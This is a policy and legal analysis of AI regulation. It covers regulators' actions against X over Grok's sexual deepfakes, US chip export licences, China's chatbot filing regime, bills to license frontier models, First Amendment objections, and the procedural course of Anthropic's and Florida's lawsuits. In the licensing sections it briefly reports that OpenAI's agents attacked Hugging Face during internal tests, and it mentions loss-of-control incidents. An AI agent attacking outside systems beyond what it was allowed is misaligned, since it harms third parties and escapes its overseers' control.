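| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | Open; narrowed in October |
| California's attorney general | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair competition | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | Still investigating in February |
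| European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Opened an investigation of X on 26 January | Undecided in early December |
| Data Protection Commission (Ireland) | GDPR, Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 | Announced an inquiry into X on 17 February | No decision announced |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February | Investigating judges in charge since May |

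The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days in January.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds that X may have had to submit a special risk report before adding Grok's features to the platform. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X might argue that Grok is a separate product from another company, which would be hard to defend for the Grok account that replies to users' posts on X but more persuasive for the standalone Grok app.

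Ofcom's case has a similar limit. Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on a platform like any other post, but according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, it does not cover chatbots that let users talk only to the chatbot, do not search several websites and cannot produce pornography. In October Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to children for the time being, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom is still investigating X over illegal content, for which the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

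Privacy law applies regardless of what counts as a platform, because turning a photograph of a real person into a fake nude uses personal data wherever it happens. The Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X had a legal basis for this use, built in safeguards and assessed the impact in advance. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened investigations of both X and xAI on 3 February, so it can also pursue the developer (ICO, 2026). *X marks the spot*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls privacy law arguably the more straightforward route, since the legal questions are not new.

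California demanded in a cease-and-desist letter that xAI stop creating and distributing the images. Such a letter is only a warning, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know about the problem.

Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, reports that the French investigation began before the scandal, in January 2025, with complaints that X had manipulated its algorithm. Prosecutors added Holocaust denial by Grok that November and the sexual images the following January. X denies any wrongdoing and calls the case political. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk for a voluntary interview on 20 April, but he did not attend. On 6 May they passed the case to investigating judges. Their statement, Parquet de Paris (2026), lists nine groups of offences, including complicity in possessing child abuse images and distributing sexual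 deepfakes. In it, prosecutors ask the judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision to hold a trial.

### What a block, a fine and a criminal inquiry achieved

Blocks produced the quickest changes. OpenAI met most of the Garante's conditions within four weeks, and Malaysia and Indonesia restored Grok within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. The Italian result is clearer because OpenAI was responding to a specific list of conditions. X was under pressure from many governments at once, so its changes cannot be credited to the blocks alone. Those changes also did not fully work. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that sexualised deepfakes were still available.

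A block also harms people who have done nothing wrong. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days without ChatGPT, then recovered as more people used tools to get around the block. A block works best against a company that wants to return to the market. OpenAI had a reason to negotiate, but DeepSeek at first did not try to.

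The fine against OpenAI has achieved very little so far, since the company never paid it and the court cancelled the guarantee. Appeals delay other fines too. PPC Land cites noyb's claim that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large companies, with billions still under appeal. Fines under the Digital Services Act are also slow. The European Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached some preliminary findings in October 2025. Its preliminary findings on scam advertisements in the same case came only on 3 December 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At a similar pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come between July 2027 and August 2028. However, unlike blocks, fines can punish past conduct after a company has changed its product.

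The Paris inquiry is the only one of these cases that threatens individuals, and the prosecutors could search X's offices without waiting for the company to answer questions. They have not yet been able to question Musk. If he ignores the judges as well, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation, but it would not bring him to France (Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026)). Investigators may also be unable to get evidence held in America, because the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help, calling the inquiry an attempt to interfere with a company that the First Amendment protects (Euronews' *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts* (2026)).

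X could also argue that the prosecutors are biased. In a book published in September, Johanna Brousse, who heads their cybercrime section, called for Musk to face formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). The request was already public, so the book does not show bias by itself, but a defence lawyer would certainly cite it.

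## Licences: permission before building, selling or releasing

A licence is official permission that a company must hold before it begins an activity. Without one, the activity is unlawful, even if it would hurt nobody. Privacy regulators and prosecutors, by contrast, usually step in after a chatbot is in public use.

Registration, notification and enforcement after the fact are lighter tools than licences, though they can look similar on paper. A company that has to register gives an authority its name and some details, and can then start. A company that has to notify an authority reports what it plans to do or what has happened, and carries on unless the authority objects. The confidential summaries of internal risks that developers send to California under SB 53 are a kind of notification. Under enforcement after the fact, a company needs no approval and faces action only if it breaks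 a rule. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is enforcement of this kind, because the developer can release the model first.

| | Licence | Registration | Notification | Enforcement after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The company applies | The company enters its details | The company reports | The authority investigates |
| Who bears the delay | The company, which has to wait | Almost nobody | The public, unless the law sets a waiting period | The public, because the activity continues |
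| Who must prove what | The company: that it meets the conditions | The company: that its details are correct | The authority: that it has grounds to object | The authority: that the company broke the law |
| Who must sue | A company that officials refuse | The authority, if a company fails to register | The authority, unless it can issue orders itself | Usually the authority in the US; in the EU, a company that contests a decision |

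The difference between a licence and a notification matters most when officials do nothing, because a company that needs a licence cannot release its product without their approval, while one that only has to notify them can go ahead. Some laws combine the two. In the US, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then complete the deal unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

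### Export licences for chips

No US law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. But the US licenses exports of the chips that developers need, which gives it some control over who can train a large model abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The exporter applies for the licence, and BIS reviews the application with other departments.

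A new licence requirement can be expensive. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within the earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

An exporter's chance of getting a licence depends heavily on how officials review applications. For years they applied a "presumption of denial" to advanced chips for China, so exporters could apply but could expect a refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that in January 2026 BIS moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough supply and that an independent American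 laboratory has tested the chips.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

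The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. The largest developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers data centres much too small for a frontier training run. An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing work between sites, because linked data centres count together.

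A change of use after a lawful sale can also require a licence. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips for local customers needs one if it later wants to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese developer. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

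Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had already told exporters that the existing licence requirement also applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Supplying chips to such a subsidiary is fairly easy to describe as an export to a Chinese company. But a company accused of breaking the old rules could reasonably argue that they did not cover renting a subsidiary time on someone else's chips.

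BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such a case. In most areas of federal law, a challenger could cite the rule's origin to ask whether the responsible agency had exercised its own judgement, but here the challenger would first have to find a court willing to hear the question.

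The US also briefly required licences for models themselves. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that put export controls on the weights of closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights.

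### The Entity List and Zhipu

Licensing can also target particular companies. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations, and anyone sending them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules generally needs a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe the company's activities threaten US national security or foreign policy. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote.

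In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. BIS said Zhipu's AI research was helping modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Two months later BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. In 2019 BIS had listed SenseTime and other makers of facial-recognition software over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang.

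Being on the list doesn't ban a company's models, and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai abroad, has kept publishing new ones. The listing cuts Zhipu off from American suppliers and makes foreign ones nervous, but the company can still use Chinese chips or chips it already had. It is hard to say how much the listing itself slowed Zhipu, because the general restrictions on chips for China already applied.

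### Why so few export disputes reach a judge

A company can normally challenge a federal decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from this kind of review and from the usual duty to invite public comments before making a rule. BIS put the November rule into effect first and is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

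A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond what the statute allows. Esquel, a textile group, made the second claim after BIS put one of its Chinese subsidiaries on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. It held that, because ordinary review was unavailable, Esquel had to show an obvious violation of the statute and had not done so. The phone maker Xiaomi, by contrast, won an injunction in 2021 against its inclusion on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military. The Administrative Procedure Act applied to that list, and the judge found the Pentagon's evidence weak.

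Zhipu would have a further problem with a constitutional claim, because foreign companies without a real presence in the US generally cannot rely on the Constitution's protections. American exporters have those rights but also have good reasons not to sue. Nvidia, for example, will need more licences from the officials it would be suing.

The Chinese developers affected by the November rule are even less likely to reach court, because they cannot apply for the licence themselves. The exporter or data-centre operator needs the licence and decides whether to apply, and may find it easier to drop the customer.

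### China's filing system

China controls public chatbots through a procedure it calls filing. Under measures in force since 15 August 2023, a company must file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and carry out a security assessment if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot.

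Under a technical standard that the regulator uses, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and the misuse of personal data. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A further set tests for excessive caution with acceptable questions on subjects such as Chinese culture and politics, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The company submits its results and a list of blocked keywords, and officials run their own tests.

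A filing works as a licence in practice, though it is formally a notification, because companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they open the service to the public. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the regulator cleared the first group of services. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the procedure. An app built on a model that someone else has already filed goes through a lighter registration.

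The measures do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese developer can train a very capable model without filing anything. Many of the tests concern what a chatbot tells the public about politics. China's system is good evidence that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release without stopping its industry, but much weaker evidence that such a review would catch a dangerous model, because an agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could pass a test of political answers.

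### Proposals to license frontier models

In the US, developers were among the first to suggest licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), written partly by employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that regulation was needed because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance, which for the riskiest models might mean requiring a licence to deploy and possibly one to develop. It also warned that large companies could capture the regulator.

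S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would have set up an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced AI. The text on Congress.wiki bars anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in the programme and providing the information it requires, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. A developer that ignored the rule for a month would owe at least $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. To deploy a system, a developer would have to cooperate with the evaluation but not pass it, so those clauses fall short of a full licence.

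The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further, combining a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of other advanced systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment.

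People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Much of the criticism concerns the definitions. The bill also forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the first such trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate it. The objection is a good one, because on the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw systems that frontier developers already use. That is hard to reconcile with calling it a pause on future development.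 Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness is a common standard in criminal law, but it is harsh when defendants must guess what a system "could lead to".

Several employees of AI companies support the bill, although Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, one of the nonprofits suing to halt frontier development, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

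Senators were also negotiating a draft bill that would let officials block a model's release but would not require developers to get permission for every model. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

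### Voluntary testing before release

The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary scheme, set out in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to help decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get it early so they can strengthen their defences.

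A draft from May allowed the review to take up to 90 days, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. Leading developers release major models every few months, so a 90-day review could take up most of the time between releases.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, and says the order explicitly forbids that approach. The clause states only that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, so officials cannot cite the section as a legal basis for it. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the clause does not limit agencies' powers under other statutes.

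A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on companies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, but notes that it creates a government-managed review window before release. A developer that wants federal contracts may feel less free to refuse. Outsiders also can't easily judge what participants have accepted. An official said in August that the administration had completed the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not published it on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

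### The First Amendment challenge

A law requiring licences for models would almost certainly be challenged in court. The challenge would probably rest on three premises: that code or weights are speech, that requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint (a rule that forbids speech until an official permits it), and that a prior restraint needs strict safeguards.

*Code or weights are speech.* The main support for this argument comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the US treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that the code was protected speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas. The judges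 stressed that they were not calling all software expressive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course, the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected. But it added that code also performs functions, so the government has more room to regulate it than it would an essay.

*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and no new appeals ruling followed. *Junger* remains binding in Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee.

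Weights also differ from source code, which programmers write and can read. A training process produces weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the ordinary sense. A developer can answer that researchers study and modify published weights, and that the Supreme Court has treated creating and distributing information as speech. These points seem enough to give weights some protection, but the comparison with Bernstein explaining an idea to colleagues is weak.

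*A licence to publish is a prior restraint.* If weights are speech, this premise is fairly strong against a rule that forbids posting them online without approval. The government would reply that it is licensing a dangerous tool, regardless of what the weights express. In 2002 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to Chicago's permit requirement for large events in parks, because officials did not consider what the speakers wanted to say. A licence that depends on whether a model can break into computers resembles the park permit, but one that depends on the model's political answers, as in China, would be censorship under American law.

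*Prior restraints need strict safeguards.* In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and prove that the film was unprotected. So when a licence restricts speech, the Constitution can shift much of the usual burden from the applicant to officials. The *Bernstein* panel raised related objections to the encryption rules, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for some applications and left applicants without real access to a judge. Today's export controls still lack ordinary judicial review, so a licensing system for published weights that copied them would have similar defects.

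Courts can allow even a prior restraint if the danger is great enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend export controls on files for 3D-printed guns. The court gave great weight to national security and did not decide whether the controls violated free speech. Courts might be as cautious about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, particularly because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it.

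The strength of a developer's argument against a licence requirement depends on which activity needs the licence. The argument is strongest for publishing weights, since anyone can then copy, study and alter them. The Sanders–Casar bill is especially vulnerable to it because the bill also forbids possession, so a researcher who downloads a published model could be committing a crime.

When a company sells access to a model, it keeps the weights and shares only the output. Requiring a licence for that service looks more like ordinary business regulation, at least if approval depends on security and testing. The developer could still argue that the requirement delays speech its customers want to receive, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

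A licence to train a model is probably the easiest kind to defend, because training happens in a data centre without an audience, and a threshold based on computing power does not depend on any message. A developer could compare the rule to a licence requirement for printing presses, which courts would surely strike down. That comparison would have some force if the threshold were low enough to cover universities and small companies. It is less convincing for a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and could produce a system able to attack other people's computers.

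### Whether licensing would be worth the cost

Supporters argue first that some harms are irreversible. Penalties and damages work tolerably well for a misleading advertisement, but they cannot undo a pandemic or delete every copy of a model's weights. A critic can reply that licensing helps only if officials can recognise a dangerous model, when even developers lack good tests for some of the abilities that worry them. A licence needed only for release would also have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal tests. These objections are strong against licensing release alone but weaker against licensing training or testing, because an inspector can check whether a test environment is secure without predicting everything the model will do.

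Supporters also point out that the developer holds most of the information. California has spent months trying to get a full list of OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents, while a company that needs a licence has a strong reason to answer quickly. Casar made a related point when he said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Opponents can answer that a reporting duty with powers of inspection would produce the same information without stopping anyone's work. That might be true if the penalties were large enough to deter companies from withholding information, but the penalties under SB 53 are too small to do so.

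The oldest objection to licensing is capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and they employ many of the experts who would write the tests. Altman's early support for a licence made some people suspect that OpenAI wanted to keep smaller competitors out. Requiring licences only above a high threshold removes most of the compliance burden from start-ups, but it doesn't stop the biggest companies from influencing the rules. Capture is also a risk without licensing. SB 53 already gives developers considerable influence by letting each one write its own safety rules.

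Delay also harms people. A better model might find a software flaw before criminals do or help to develop a medicine, and the people who would have benefited rarely know what they missed. Congress could limit the delay by treating an application as approved if officials do not object within, say, 30 days, as merger law does. The regulator would then need enough staff to review applications in time, or dangerous models would be approved by default. The EU's AI Office, with 40 people working on AI safety, would struggle to meet such a deadline if several developers applied at once.

 

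Officials could also use a licence as leverage over companies they dislike. When Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon used its power over purchasing to blacklist the company. A licence would give officials power over a company's whole business. Officials have already used export licences as leverage. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences, although the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Neither company sued, because each preferred paying to losing the market.

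Supporters of licensing can reply that the law could restrain officials with written criteria, short deadlines, an independent board and full review by a judge. Those protections would help a good deal and make a licence more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Congress would have to include them deliberately, because it left ordinary judicial review out of export control.

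## Which questions courts decide first, and how disputes end

Outside export control, a company can usually get a judge to review a government's action against it. But before the judge considers who is right, the plaintiff has to show that it may sue, that it is in the right court and that the dispute is ready for a decision. Many early rulings in the AI disputes concerned these matters, or what should happen while the case was pending. Quite a few of the disputes will probably end without a court deciding whether anyone broke the law.

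### Who may sue, and when

A plaintiff in a federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. California had not fined xAI when the company challenged the state's training-data law, and xAI could sue only because the state would not rule out enforcing the law. Anthropic had to prove standing even though the Pentagon had already cancelled its contracts. In its 8 April order, the D.C. Circuit reminded the company to cite evidence establishing a "substantial probability" of standing.

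Attorneys general seldom have trouble establishing standing in their own states' courts, because state statutes authorise them to sue. Nonprofits trying to halt frontier development have much more difficulty, because California requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property.

A dispute must also be ripe, meaning developed enough for a court to decide. The law under which Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit provides for review of "covered procurement actions", such as excluding a supplier from a contract. The judges therefore asked whether the Pentagon had taken any such action yet or had only announced that it would. This was an obstacle because the department could in theory find a supplier risky and then not act for months. Anthropic's petition quotes a notice in which the department said it would take all the covered actions. A second petition, which joined the first in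 June after Hegseth had refused to reconsider, probably protected Anthropic against an argument that it had sued too early, and the court went on to decide the case.

Mootness is the opposite problem, where the dispute ends before the judge can rule. Colorado has replaced its AI law, which may have made much of xAI's challenge moot. But a defendant can't always end a case by backing down. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back.

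Similarly, in Anthropic's San Francisco case, a Justice Department lawyer told Judge Lin that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic was "no longer in case", according to Lawfare's notes from a hearing. Lin ruled on the ban anyway and set it aside. Otherwise, contractors would have had to rely on a lawyer's remark in court to cancel an instruction the secretary had given in public.

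### Which court

Congress sometimes gives one court the exclusive power to review a decision. The D.C. Circuit has that power over exclusions under section 4713, the 2018 procurement law, so Anthropic had to file in two courts. If it had filed all its claims in San Francisco and the judge there had concluded in the summer that she lacked jurisdiction over some of them, the 60-day deadline for petitioning the D.C. Circuit would have passed.

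The government suggested that the law that gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive review does not let it suspend an exclusion during that review. If that is right, no court could protect a company during the review, even if the company eventually won. The judges did not have to decide this question because they refused the stay for other reasons.

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant. In a 2021 case about Ford, the Supreme Court held that a company that serves a market in a state can usually be sued there over injuries its product causes there. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in every state, so it would struggle to argue that Iowa or Texas cannot sue it in their own courts. Altman has a better argument against jurisdiction in Florida and Texas. Those states would have to point to something he did himself that was aimed at their residents, and choosing ChatGPT's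 features in San Francisco might not be enough.

The place of suit mattered in Florida's earlier case against Meta, filed in 2023 over children's privacy. About a year later, a federal judge in California held that the federal court in Florida had no jurisdiction over the claim under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, because such claims generally belong where the defendant is located. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that the state had unsuccessfully pointed to a Meta payments subsidiary incorporated in Florida. That ruling may be one reason Florida was careful to say that it was not enforcing COPPA against OpenAI.

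### Moving a case out of state court

A defendant can move ("remove") a case from state to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. Companies often remove cases on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states. That ground isn't available against a state, because a state is not a citizen of any state. OpenAI therefore had to argue that Florida's suit really depended on federal law.

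On 10 July Florida asked the federal court to send the case back to state court, according to WQCS. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) quotes the state as calling OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", and reports its claim that they were an attempt to delay the case. The court granted Florida's request in September. According to Mealey's, the court rejected an argument based on complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which a federal statute replaces a state claim so thoroughly that the claim counts as federal from the start. Federal law generally forbids appeals against this kind of order, so the case will probably stay in Florida's courts.

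"Frivolous" seems too strong. A year earlier, another federal judge had refused to send Florida's suit against Snap back to state court, though that suit relied on a different state law. He also denied the state's request for a temporary injunction because he found that the law, which bans children from some social media, was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025)). He had already blocked parts of that law in a case brought by the technology industry. A company with such a ruling in its favor has an obvious reason to prefer federal court.

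Removal matters even more when many states sue, because a panel of federal judges can send similar federal cases to one judge for pretrial work. Florida's suit against Meta went through that process. But nobody can combine cases pending in the courts of different states. By early December, no reported ruling had moved or combined the eight states' October suits against OpenAI. OpenAI may have to argue about puffery and Section 230 before eight judges, or more if Florida and Texas are included.

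California has coordinated many of the private suits over ChatGPT within its own courts, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group Tech Justice Law, which had helped file a dozen suits in the state before October, filed four more on the day the eight states sued and expected the new suits to join the same proceeding.

### Two hundred days

Anthropic's two cases started on the same day, so they are easy to compare. Cases can move at a different pace when a state sues, as in Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June.

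| Case | Event | Date in 2026 | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Preliminary injunction | 26 March | 17 |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Refusal of a stay | 8 April | 30 |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Oral argument | 19 May | 71 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Summary judgment | 27 August | 171 |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | Judgment | 25 September | 200 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Return to state court reported | 10 September | 101 |
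| Florida v. OpenAI | State requests a temporary injunction | 28 September | 119 |

Anthropic's petition straight to the appeals court took longer than the ordinary lawsuit, though this route is supposed to be quicker because there is no trial and only one round of review before the Supreme Court. The judges expedited the briefs, giving Anthropic two weeks for its opening brief and the government another two to answer, but then took 129 days after the argument to decide.

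The early rulings had more effect on Anthropic's business than the final ones. Lin's injunction took effect on 2 April, after a seven-day delay. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency order to suspend the injunction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The president's ban and Hegseth's boycott were therefore in force for 34 days, from 27 February. The exclusion under section 4713 had been in force for more than 200 days when the D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic would have been excluded for that time even if it had won.

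### Why two courts weighed the harm differently

The D.C. Circuit's test for a stay is almost the same as the test for a preliminary injunction. The court considers whether the company has made a "strong showing" that it will win, whether it faces irreparable harm, whether a stay would harm others, and whether a stay is in the public interest. When the opponent is the government, the last two factors merge.

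In April, the D.C. Circuit decided on the balance of harms alone. It called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win.

The court accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm. Lost revenue usually doesn't qualify, because a defendant can pay it back later, but Anthropic had no way to recover its losses from the government. The judges gave several reasons for thinking the harm was limited. Amodei had said publicly on 5 March that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. He had also told employees that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app was second in the App Store. The company also had not shown that the Pentagon's action had stopped it from speaking during the case, so the judges treated its constitutional claims as mostly about money too.

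Judge Lin saw much greater harm, writing in August that the measures threatened to "cripple" the company and citing damage to its reputation as well as lost business. Lin also counted the effect on others. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies had told the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers, and trade associations said contractors feared the same treatment.

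Some of the difference arose because Lin was reviewing much broader measures than the D.C. Circuit. Timing also mattered, because by 8 April Lin's injunction was already protecting Anthropic against the broader measures, which left less harm for the D.C. Circuit to prevent. Anthropic had sent Lin's ruling to the D.C. Circuit on the evening she issued it, hoping it would help, but it may have hurt Anthropic's case there.

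The courts also disagreed about what counts as harm to free speech. A plurality of the Supreme Court wrote in 1976 that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit looked for evidence that Anthropic had stopped speaking out. That approach disadvantages a company that keeps criticising the government after being punished for it, because the continued criticism becomes evidence that the company does not need protection.

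On the government's side, the D.C. Circuit said a stay would make the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war. This is less convincing than it sounds, because suspending a designation does not force anybody to buy Claude, as Lin (2026) had expressly said in the March injunction. The point about contractors is stronger, since a stay would have let them keep using Claude in the department's work. But as Clearinghouse notes, the department was also requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it barred contractors from using it. That requirement makes it hard for the department to argue that each additional week of use is dangerous.

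### Why the states' suits take longer

Anthropic's cases were quick partly because there was little evidence to collect. The government had to defend its decision using the record it was based on, which Lin called "slim", and the parties agreed on most of the facts. Florida has to prove what OpenAI said, how people understood it, what the company knew and how many violations there were. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's files, and OpenAI can dispute nearly all of it.

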